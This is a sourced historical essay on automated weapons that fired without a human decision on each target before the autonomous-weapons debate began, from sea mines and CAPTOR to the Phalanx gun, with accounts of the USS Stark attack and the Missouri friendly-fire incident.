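# How Automated Weapons Became Accepted Before the Debate on Autonomous Weapons

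## How a weapon can choose its own target, and when people began to argue about it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had weapons that fit this definition for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship, entered service in 1980. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons of this kind, which can fire by themselves while a person watches. Some sea mines, anti-tank munitions and expendable drones also find their own targets, though specialists disagree about which of these count as autonomous weapons. Organised public argument about such weapons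 began only around 2012, when many of them were already routine equipment.

### The steps from detection to attack

In most attacks on a distant target, a person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, track it, rank it against other threats, decide whether to attack, fire, and check the result, in roughly that order.

*Introduction*, a chapter for student naval officers that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, describes an officer in charge of a cruiser's weapons off the coast of a hostile state. A receiver picks up an aircraft's radar signal and shows its direction, and the ship's long-range radar then finds the aircraft's position. Using a stored library of known radars, the receiver matches the signal to a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles, and a second radar measures the aircraft's height, course and speed. When the aircraft's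 radar stops sweeping and fixes on a single target, the officer takes this as a sign of an imminent missile launch, concludes that it shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement, and picks a surface-to-air missile. A computer works out where the missile and aircraft will meet. The officer authorises the launch, the ship guides the missile, and a fuze sets off the warhead when it is close enough. The radar then tracks the wreck into the sea.

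Machines do most of the tasks in this story, while the officer judges intent, chooses the weapon and gives permission. There is only one aircraft, so no targets need ranking, but the chapter also covers battles with many contacts, in which computers can track them all and work out how, when and with what weapon to engage each.

Suppose now that the ship faces a missile a few seconds away. An engineer can replace the officer's judgement with a rule to fire if an object inside a certain distance is closing on the ship above a certain speed, on a path that will hit it. With the rule switched on, the weapon is in an automatic mode, and the same kinds of sensor and computer run the whole sequence by themselves. The readings that satisfy the rule (here speed, course and distance) are the weapon's target profile. The change need not take much new technology. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry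 of Defence wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry expected legal judgements, such as weighing civilian harm against military gain, to be far harder to automate. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, criticised the note.

In an automatic attack, people make their decisions in advance. They write the rule, set the thresholds, and turn the mode on. Whoever turns it on has judged that anything meeting the rule in that place and during those hours will be a legitimate target, but nobody decides whether to attack a particular object.

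Target profiles are crude compared with what a person might take into account. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that target recognition software has worked on the same principle since the 1970s. It checks whether a signature matches a stored template. It often recognizes tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. The software makes more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background, and it cannot tell whether civilians are standing next to the target. The report does not consider these limits a fundamental problem for many existing systems, because crews use the software to help them make their own decisions, in places where civilians are unlikely to be.

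SIPRI's dataset held 154 military systems that automated some part of targeting. A person still decided whether to fire in 50 of them, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and the researchers could not establish which was true of 31. Nearly all the rest carried no weapons. The figure of 49 is a minimum, because the dataset covers only the largest arms-producing countries and leaves out guided munitions, including sensor-fuzed ones, whose own sensors determine whether and when they detonate against a target.

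### How much a person still decides

Soldiers and diplomats usually sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from sensing to firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The same weapon can fit different labels depending on its mode. Many air defence systems have several modes, and crews are meant to use the automatic one only when threats come too fast for them to handle.

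US policy also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific target groups that a human has already selected. Homing torpedoes are the classic example. With Germany's Zaunkönig, from the Second World War, the submarine's crew picked the ship. The torpedo then ran straight for 400 metres, switched on underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

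Three labels leave out a lot of detail. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), adapted a finer scale from research on how people supervise machinery. Sharkey (2016) argued in *Staying in the loop* that such a scale would make command clearer and responsibility easier to allocate. Sharkey (2018) described the five levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* and judged each one.

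| Level | Division of work | Loop term | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | In | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | In | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On | Unacceptable |
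| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Out | Unacceptable |

Sharkey objects even to level 3, where a person approves every attack, because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings, published in 2006, on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. They were allocating missiles already in the air, so it is a matter of judgement how far the result applies to a crew under attack. Sharkey also worries about level 2 if the list is ranked, because a hurried operator may just take the top entry.

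At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in time, which in Sharkey's view undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the law of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept the scale but reworded this level to say that the program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can still override and abort. Their wording leaves out the time limit on objecting, which is most of the difficulty.

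On paper, an operator who does nothing stops the attack at level 3 and lets it through at level 4, but in practice this difference can disappear. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, that when such a system operates at machine speed, the required approval becomes a time-limited veto. For example, an operator might have ten seconds to judge a symbol on a screen that the computer has already labelled hostile, without being able to see the object itself. The operator is free to refuse but has almost no basis for doing so. Bode and Watts therefore class level 3 as "on the loop", because the operator only reacts to what the machine proposes. The usual definition classes it as "in the loop", which describes the procedure accurately but may mislead readers about the operator's experience.

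Supervisors on the loop can lose control in the same way. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in April 2013 that the power to override a machine may mean little, because the machine may decide too fast and on information the supervisor can't easily get. He described such supervisors as "de facto out of the loop" in a passage that Scharre and Horowitz reprint. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a crew may not be able to prevent the first mistaken shot. They argue that the crew can still prevent the next one and, because it sits beside the weapon, can shut down the hardware if the software fails. The first shot, however, may already have done serious harm.

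### Automatic or autonomous

Governments and engineers also disagree about whether a weapon that fires by itself is "autonomous" or merely "automatic". In one common usage, the terms describe increasing levels of complexity. An automatic device reacts mechanically to an input, as a toaster or a tripwire does. An automated one follows a longer set of programmed rules. An autonomous one chooses its own steps toward a goal, and nobody can fully predict those steps from its program. On this scale a landmine is automatic, because it simply explodes if the weight on it falls between two values.

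The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom Bode and Watts cite, draws the line elsewhere. He uses "automation" for machines that run through a fixed sequence and calls a machine autonomous when its sensors determine what it does next. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, though it isn't clever. So is a Phalanx in automatic mode, which is probably no more than automated on the first scale. SIPRI found it difficult in practice to place a given system in one category, and Scharre and Horowitz see "no clear boundaries" between the categories.

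The choice between "automatic" and "autonomous" matters politically. The Ministry of Defence has defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that critics call unrealisable. In a House of Commons debate in June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister could therefore say that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and also that some British defensive systems "can currently operate in automatic mode" within parameters that a person sets. A House of Lords committee later urged the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'. There is a fair case for keeping the two words apart, because a gun that follows fixed rules is easier to predict than a machine that plans, and commanders and lawyers want predictability. But the distinction also allowed the government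 to discuss autonomous weapons as something it did not have.

In its directive of November 2012, the US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons by function. A weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. This definition can include a very simple machine but excludes even a very sophisticated one if it attacks only targets a person has picked.

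### When the argument began

A few specialists had raised the alarm earlier. ICRAC convened a group of experts whose Berlin Statement of 2010 warned against losing human control over the use of lethal force, and in March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In November 2012, the same month as the US directive, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against "killer robots". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. Article 36 remarked in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) that some deployed weapons already made the final choice of target. In May 2014 governments held their first talks on the subject in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By then Phalanx had been in service for 34 years, and 25 navies would eventually use it. The US Navy had operated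 Aegis, its ship-based air defence system, for 31 years, and the Soviet Union had introduced Drozd, which shoots down rockets aimed at tanks, in 1983.

The campaigners' most influential idea also dates from April 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked how much control that meant. It proposed a standard of "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

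UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase. It describes the phrase as useful because diplomats could use it without first predicting where the technology would go. It also notes that speakers were dropping the last three words, which left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, certain functions of it, or each attack. Some thought a person must make every decision to attack, while others thought reliable design could supply enough control beforehand.

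CNAS (2015) came closer to the second camp after studying how armed forces used weapons at the time. According to the paper, operators must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge that the action is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

Existing weapons complicate any such definition. Roff and Moyes (2016) listed among the open questions how far current practice should shape expectations for the future. Weapons already in service would almost automatically meet a standard drawn from current practice, but some might fail one set independently of it. Scharre and Horowitz complained that ICRAC's proposed minimum standards, read strictly, would outlaw weapons as old as the catapult. Article 36, by contrast, feared that without a clear definition of control there would be "a slippery slope towards less human control", since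 ship-mounted anti-missile guns and some sensor-fuzed weapons already attacked based on sensor readings alone.

People argued for years about what the older weapons cost, whether they worked and whom they killed by mistake, but not about handing the decision to attack to a machine. In 2014 UNIDIR observed that Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence had met little resistance over their degree of autonomy, and suggested finding out why.

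There are two competing interpretations of that silence. Bode and Watts argue that air defence systems set a precedent that eroded human control, because armed forces came through practice to treat a very small human role as appropriate without debate. Scharre and Horowitz see a record of responsible use, in which crews supervised weapons limited to narrow defensive tasks, aimed them at objects rather than people, and stayed close enough to switch them off.

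## Sea mines and land mines that sense their targets

Navies have laid sea mines since the middle of the nineteenth century. A sea mine fires without a human decision on each target. In 1907 governments wrote a treaty about such mines, Hague Convention VIII, whose full title includes the word "automatic". The delegates worried mainly about the danger to merchant ships.

### What the 1907 convention required

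The heavy use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 led governments to seek rules. According to the historical note in *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, they wanted to protect neutral trade and to keep enemy merchant ships safe from attack without warning. They did not try for a ban, and the convention's preamble, as published by the U.S. State Department, states that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" these mines.

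The convention covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a drifting mine within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. A navy could not mine an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. It had to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful ships, and if it stopped watching its mines, it had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. After the war, it had to do its utmost to remove its mines.

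Some of these rules were easy to get around. A navy that mined a trading port only had to claim some other purpose. The convention applied only if every state in a war had joined it, and it has not strictly applied in any war since. The delegates meant to reopen the question within about seven years, but the Third Peace Conference never met. The US Navy seems to have forgotten that the United States ratified the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) records American ratification in February 1909, while *Mine Warfare*, a manual of the US Navy and Marine Corps, states that the United States never ratified it but has always followed its rules.

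The convention allowed a drifting mine to stay dangerous for at most an hour after a person stopped controlling it, so it already contained an idea of human control. That control concerned where the mine was and how long it stayed dangerous. The convention has no rule about who decides that a mine should explode under a particular ship. If a mine sank a neutral steamer, the sinking was wrong because the steamer was neutral, not because no person had decided to sink it.

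### How an influence mine detects a ship

A contact mine has about the crudest possible target profile because it responds to anything that knocks against it. In one common design, the blow breaks a vial of fluid, which completes a battery that fires the charge.

An influence mine senses the disturbance that a ship causes around itself, so it can fire without being struck. A magnetic mine detects the ship's distortion of the earth's magnetic field. It may contain a delicately balanced needle that swings until it closes a circuit, or a coil that produces a current when the field changes fast enough. An acoustic mine has underwater microphones that respond to the frequency, loudness and duration of the noise from a ship's propeller, engines and hull. A pressure mine reacts to the zone of low pressure beneath a moving hull, an effect that grows with the ship's speed, as FAS's *Introduction to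 Naval Weapons Engineering* explains. Surface waves can disturb a pressure sensor, so designers combine it with another kind of sensor. A combined mine fires only if every sensor receives its signal within a set period. The minefield's planner chooses how strong and how long the signals must be.

The planner can also set the mine's timing, mostly to defeat minesweepers. *Mine Warfare* describes arming delays that keep a mine inactive for several minutes to a year after it is laid. With a ship counter set to five, four ships cross safely and the fifth sets off the mine. A dormant period between counts stops a minesweeper from using up the count in a single pass, and another circuit can make the mine active for only some seconds in every interval. With these settings, a navy may not know in which month a mine will explode or under which ship.

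The manual defines a valid target for the firing circuit as "an enemy vessel of a given size". The sensors can roughly measure a ship's size, but they cannot determine whose ship it is. The manual states elsewhere that a mine "recognizes no friends" once it is laid.

In 1984, a clandestine minefield disrupted merchant shipping in the Red Sea. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, describes how British divers recovered a modern Soviet seabed mine designed to explode when it detected a passing ship's magnetic and acoustic signature. Suspicion fell on a Libyan merchant ship with a damaged stern ramp.

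Some mines instead connect by cable to a control station, usually on shore, whose crew tracks approaching ships and fires when a ship comes within range. In some designs the crew can switch the mines to an automatic mode, in which each works as an influence mine.

*Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) points out that the 1907 convention strictly covers only contact mines, yet it was still the only treaty that dealt directly with mine warfare at sea. Lawyers fill the gap with general principles. A navy may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose, must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if it loses control, and must announce its minefields and record where they are. Under these principles, as in the 1907 convention, control means being able to make a minefield safe. Letts quotes an earlier book on the Iran–Iraq War as saying that nobody had challenged the lawfulness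 of mines, including influence mines, that respect these principles. Letts thinks the position is more nuanced and looks to other law, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

### CAPTOR and the case that it was safe

In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", a mine that held a homing torpedo instead of a fixed charge and so could pursue its target. The homing technique went back to the Mk 24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that first saw combat in May 1943. Like Germany's Zaunkönig, Fido steered by sound towards a vessel that the crew that launched it had already chosen, in this case a German submarine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) calls Fido the first mass-produced American weapon to automate part of an attack in this way. CAPTOR, by contrast, could wait for a submarine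 that nobody had found yet.

In 1972 the Navy applied for a patent on a weapon of this type. The inventor, Sondheimer (1974), in *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, does not use the name CAPTOR, but the design closely matches later descriptions of it:

1. An aircraft, submarine or ship drops the weapon. The anchor separates from the capsule, and a thin line holds the capsule upright at a preset depth.
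2. After a set delay, a timer switches on the power for the sensors.
3. A passive sonar, which sends out no sound of its own, picks up noise from all directions. A filter weakens surface and background noise and lets through the sounds of man-made objects under water.
4. If a sound could come from a target, a second sonar sends out pulses and receives the echoes. Its beam favours submerged objects over surface ships, and the processor passes only echoes of the right size from within the torpedo's reach.
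5. The capsule opens and releases the torpedo, which finds the submarine with its own sensors.

Because no person takes part after the first step, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon, but he thinks the risk of it attacking the wrong target was "extremely low". He argues that there were no civilian objects under the sea, and that the mine did not respond to surface ships and reacted only to a particular type of acoustic signature. He adds that friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

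Work is nearly right about civilians, since hardly anything but warships moved under water in 1979, and a trawler or liner overhead did not fit CAPTOR's target profile. But his argument leaves out neutral submarines, which, like neutral ships on the surface, are not lawful targets. According to the U.S. National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001), the United States intended CAPTOR mainly for allied and international waters. A neutral submarine might well pass through international waters, and its captain could avoid the minefield only if Washington announced it, as the principles that Letts lists require. The announcement would also have warned Soviet captains.

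The patent supports Work's point about the narrow target profile, at least for surface ships. Its claims include several ways of screening them out, but no way of telling a Soviet submarine from an American one. A veterans' website, the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, likewise describes the finished weapon as able to tell submarines from ships by their sound. Work's account relies on friendly submarines staying away, which suggests that the Navy did not depend on the mine to distinguish friend from enemy.

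Allied crews therefore relied for protection mostly on charts of the minefields and the discipline to stay out of them. The charts had to be accurate, but *Mine Warfare* notes that aircraft, which did most of the Navy's minelaying, place mines less precisely than ships do. The National Research Council also found a general perception in the Navy that mines limit its own movements as much as an adversary's. Still, a submarine force that knows which waters to avoid has a simple and fairly dependable safeguard that merchant crews in the Red Sea did not have.

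None of this was tested in war. In 2001 the council wrote that the United States had attempted no significant mining since 1972, seven years before CAPTOR entered service. Work's case for CAPTOR rests on its design, and the weapon does not support his wider argument from eight decades of combat experience.

In the 1980s the complaint in Washington was that the Navy had too few mines. *An Assessment of the Navy's Mine Warfare Mission*, a 1981 audit by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the Navy would struggle to carry out even the most limited mining operation. According to the Naval Submarine League, Congressman Thomas Hartnett could not believe that the Navy's 1987 budget requested no sea mines. The league itself thought that CAPTOR mines, at about $350,000 each, made sense only in a few parts of the world. By 2001 the Navy was withdrawing most of them because the Soviet submarines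 they were built to stop were no longer much of a threat. The US Department of Defense's directive of November 2012 defined autonomous weapons but excluded mines from its scope.

The US Navy's planned Hammerhead mine keeps CAPTOR's basic idea but uses a newer torpedo, the Mk 54. *The Navy's New Hammerhead Mine Is a Submarine Killer* lists separate modules for sensors, for signal processing and decisions, and for communications, among others. In principle, engineers could replace the sensors or software without redesigning the mine, and a communications link might let a person switch it off remotely.

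Programmable sensing has a longer history in seabed mines. According to Seapower's *Latent Lethality*, the largest of the Navy's air-dropped, shallow-water Quickstrike mines combines magnetic, seismic and pressure sensors. The National Research Council reported that the Navy had developed, but was not buying, a new Quickstrike sensor unit that planners could program to respond to quiet diesel submarines, fast patrol boats and hovercraft. Such a unit could make a mine more selective, but it could also add small, fast craft to the target profile, and many civilians travel in small craft.

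### The ban on anti-personnel land mines

In 1997 governments adopted the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Letts contrasts the urgency of that effort with the single old treaty on sea mines. Work's reasons for calling CAPTOR safe help explain the difference, because none of them applies to land mines. Civilians live and farm where armies lay mines, and a child can set off a pressure plate just as a soldier can. The people at risk usually have no map of the mines, and many come across one years after the war.

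The treaty's preamble cites the harm done by mines, which "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", most of them civilians, obstruct reconstruction and prevent refugees from returning. Its legal basis is the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and the rule against unnecessary suffering. It does not object to a weapon exploding without a human decision. Campaigners came closer to that objection when they argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier's footstep from a child's. But a better sensor could in principle solve that problem, and it would still leave the objection that a person ought to decide.

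The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A soldier may therefore watch a path and set off a Claymore (a charge that throws steel balls in one direction) by hand, but may not attach a tripwire to it. Although the distinction depends on whether the soldier or the victim sets off the mine, the drafters' stated reason for the ban was the casualties. Governments gave the same reason when they banned cluster munitions in 2008.

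The ban does not cover mines designed for use against vehicles, and some of these are far more elaborate than a pressure plate. Russia's PTKM-1R, which Russian forces have used in Ukraine, detects an approaching vehicle by its sound and ground vibration. It then throws a small warhead into the air, which finds the vehicle with its own sensors and fires a slug of metal down through the roof. The American M93 Hornet, a 1990s design, works in much the same way. The vehicle may be tens of metres from the mine. Tractors and buses also make noise and shake the ground, so the danger to civilians depends heavily on how narrowly engineers set the target profile and where soldiers place the mine.

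In Ukraine, Russian forces have also used the POM-3, an anti-personnel mine with a seismic sensor that responds to footsteps. Human Rights Watch reported its use in the Kharkiv region in March 2022. The organisation had by then campaigned against killer robots for more than nine years, but it condemned the POM-3 as a land mine, under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia has never joined.

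## Phalanx and other close-in guns on warships

Navies built guns that fire by themselves largely because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have a minute or less to respond.

Western navies began to take anti-ship missiles seriously after 21 October 1967, when two small Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles, four months after the Six-Day War. According to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval guns, fleets had until then prepared mainly to shoot down piloted aircraft, and warships had no real defence against a small missile flying fast and low. Even a small country could afford such missiles.

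### From the Eilat to the Coral Sea

The US Navy worked on two short-range defences at once, a missile and a gun. According to Naval Gazing, a blog on naval history, it wanted the gun quickly, so the manufacturer, General Dynamics, built Phalanx around a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon that American fighter aircraft already carried. The control system was new. Two radars above the gun fed a computer, allowing a single unit to search for missiles, rank them, aim, fire and cease fire. The ship had to supply little more than clear deck space, electricity, cooling water and data on its heading, so the Navy could bolt Phalanx onto almost any vessel, including supply ships.

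In 1973 the Navy put a Phalanx prototype on USS King. In January 1973 it also tried two of the Army's Vulcan anti-aircraft guns on USS Coontz. A sailor aimed one through a gunsight while a crewmate gave him the range by telephone, and a radar and fire control system aimed the other. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* records that the Navy decided neither was an effective anti-aircraft weapon and replaced them around 1977. Since the Navy also found the radar-directed gun ineffective, the trial does not show that the human gunner was too slow.

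The Navy tested Phalanx off the California coast between January and March 1974. In May, Les Aspin, a member of the House of Representatives, publicised GAO auditors' findings on the tests. The Press' *Faulty Phalanx* (1974), a news agency story printed in New Zealand, reports that the gun's radar mistook Santa Barbara Island for a fast-moving target. In another test, Phalanx tracked a US destroyer, the Hollister, locked on to it and classified it as hostile. Aspin said the country had no urgent need for "an automatic gun that attacks islands and friendly ships". The auditors traced the fault to clutter from the radar reflections of large objects. They thought it deserved considerable attention because a ship carrying Phalanx would often sail with others.

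The automatic mode came up in Congress six years before the gun entered service. Aspin complained about which targets the gun picked and questioned whether it was worth the money. In the remarks The Press carried, neither he nor the auditors objected in principle to a gun that picks targets. Engineers could address such complaints by improving the radar, and the Navy told the auditors it was already working on the problem.

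The later tests went much better. In 1975 the Navy fired several kinds of missile at an empty destroyer carrying Phalanx, and the gun destroyed them all. In 1977, during trials on USS Bigelow, Phalanx detected small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy radar jamming. That trial addressed the most embarrassing part of the 1974 report, whether or not the Navy designed it with Aspin in mind. Production began in 1978. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the first orders as 23 systems for the United States and 14 for export. The aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980, and support ships began to receive them in 1984.

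Auditors repeatedly examined Phalanx, mostly because of its cost. GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1987) reported that material prices were overstated on contracts for Phalanx and the Standard Missile. A few years later, GAO's *1992 Navy Budget* identified $24.7 million of Phalanx money that Congress might take back. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Naval Supply Systems Command Needs to Improve Cost Effectiveness of Purchases* (2014) examined how the Navy made purchases for the gun.

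Environmental campaigners objected to the Phalanx's first rounds because they contained depleted uranium, a very dense metal that is toxic and slightly radioactive. The Navy began switching to tungsten around 1988, but it was still firing uranium rounds into the sea off Washington State at the time of the protest reported in *SEETHING IN SEATTLE* (2003), a Military.com news item. The Navy maintained that the rounds were harmless.

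Phalanx's automatic mode first drew international criticism in 2013. That spring, Christof Heyns mentioned Phalanx in the UN report in which he called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported the mention under the headline *Navy's Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting*. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons, however, have not objected to guns of this kind.

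### How Phalanx selects a target

Phalanx fires by itself only after the crew has loaded it, switched it on and put it in automatic mode. Its search radar then turns 90 times a minute, and the computer applies three tests to whatever the radar picks up, as NavWeaps describes them:

- **Direction.** The object must be coming closer. The computer discards anything moving away.
- **Course.** The object must be able to hit the ship, given its heading and the ship's own movement.
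- **Speed.** The object must be flying faster than a set minimum and slower than a set maximum. The operator can adjust both limits.

These three tests make up most of the gun's target profile. The profile includes no test for whose aircraft or missile it is. Friendly military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe, but Phalanx does not use it. An allied jet flying low and fast towards the ship could therefore pass all three tests. According to Naval Gazing, the earliest version could also misjudge a helicopter's speed. Its radar measured speed from the frequency shift in the returning signal, and the spinning blades could make the helicopter appear to approach much faster than it was. A new radar in the next version fixed this.

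The published ranges for each step vary, probably because they describe different versions of the gun or different conditions. The table shows how long the crew has left at each step if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound.

| Step | NavWeaps | Time to impact | Naval Gazing | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the missile | 10 nautical miles | 62 seconds | 6,000 yards | 18 seconds |
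| Phalanx locks on | 5 nautical miles | 31 seconds | 4,600 yards | 14 seconds |
| Gun opens fire | 2 nautical miles | 12 seconds | 2,000 yards | 6 seconds |

The curve of the earth may hide a missile that skims the waves, leaving less time than the first row suggests. A radar 6 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 2 metres until it is about 16 kilometres away, or 53 seconds from impact. Reflections from the waves may hide it for longer. Against a missile flying twice as fast, every figure in the table halves.

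A person approving each shot would have to do so in the time between the second and third rows. That leaves 19 seconds on one set of figures and 8 on the other to judge a contact the person probably cannot see. Phalanx itself needs about three seconds to react to a new target.

Once Phalanx opens fire, it corrects its own aim, whereas ordinary gunners estimate where a moving target will be and adjust after they see a miss. Its tracking radar follows both the missile and the stream of bullets. The computer works out how far the bullets will pass from the missile and moves the gun until that distance is zero. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that this method, closed-loop spotting, makes the gun about ten times as lethal. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar, or when the target's speed and direction change abruptly, a sign that it is breaking up. Phalanx then turns to the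 next threat and can track six at a time.

The gun's maximum effective range is about 1,490 metres, which the missile covers in five seconds. The Navy's original specification required the gun to destroy the missile at least 230 yards out, because wreckage and burning fuel keep flying toward the ship. That leaves a little over four seconds of useful fire, or about 210 rounds at the early gun's rate of 3,000 a minute. The early gun's 989-round magazine lasted 20 seconds.

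The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* mentions a manual override, so Phalanx in automatic mode counts as a weapon with a human on the loop. An attentive operator might stop the gun from tracking a friendly aircraft well away from the ship, but probably no one could intervene usefully in the last four seconds. The important human decision is whether to turn on automatic mode, which the crew of USS Stark had not done.

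### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire a shot. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, completed in June 1987, which describes in detail how the crew came to leave the ship's Phalanx gun unused.

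The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons expected it to fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did. At about 20:50 the sailor who operated Phalanx left his post to go to the toilet. A more senior technician had let him go, but nobody told the officer in charge. The aircraft turned towards the ship at 21:05, and nobody in the command centre noticed. It fired the first missile at about 21:07. A lookout saw a light on the horizon, which the crew first took for another ship. When the lookout called out an inbound missile, the warning reached the bridge but not the officer in charge of weapons. The first missile hit at 21:09.

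Phalanx was on standby throughout the attack. Sharp found that nobody had switched it to its manual anti-aircraft mode or to automatic. Three days after the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. Sharp's account is the better evidence, since it draws on sworn testimony and the recorded radio traffic. Brindel also said he did not normally use the automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The gun could not in fact recognise friendly aircraft, and American commanders regarded Iraqi aircraft as friendly.

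In a 1987 news report kept by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, navy spokesman Commander Urban said that ships at Stark's level of alert typically did not have their weapons "energised". If the crew had energised Phalanx, it could have fired within five seconds.

Stark's gun had also intermittently failed one of its routine tests because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew of the fault but did not formally report it, because his staff had told him that the gun worked in an emergency setting and that the suspect part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

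In the released copy, the Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions about who was to blame. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, quotes an unclassified version in which Sharp wrote that the captain, Brindel, "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that his team's readiness for air attack had "disintegrated". The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

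The Institute's article also argues that the officer in charge should have put Phalanx in automatic mode when the aircraft turned towards the ship, but it questions whether this would have saved the ship. The missiles came in from ahead and to the left, near the limit of the arc the gun could cover, and may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. Even so, the obvious lesson for other captains was to turn on automatic mode sooner. The attack on Stark, the deadliest incident in the history of Phalanx, happened with automatic mode off.

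### USS Missouri, 1991, and the Yugiri, 1996

Four years later an American gun in automatic mode did hit another American ship. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait with several escorts. Before dawn, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm missiles at it. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other.

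The friendly fire probably happened later in the day, after this attack. NavWeaps places it during the attack, but Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, and Naval Gazing both put it later, and Parken's account is detailed enough to be convincing. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on shore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, strips of radar-reflecting material that confuse a missile's guidance. The chaff drifted between Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett, whose Phalanx was already in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the battleship.

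NavWeaps reports no injuries, while Naval Gazing reports one slight injury. The Navy described the damage as superficial. NavWeaps calls the shooting a malfunction, which is plausible, since a cloud drifting on the wind should have failed the minimum speed test. But the crews had also created a situation the gun's designers had not provided for. Phalanx has software and mechanical stops to keep it from shooting its own ship, which could not protect a ship three miles away. GAO's auditors had worried in 1974 about using the gun in a group of ships, though the fault they described was the gun locking on to the ships themselves.

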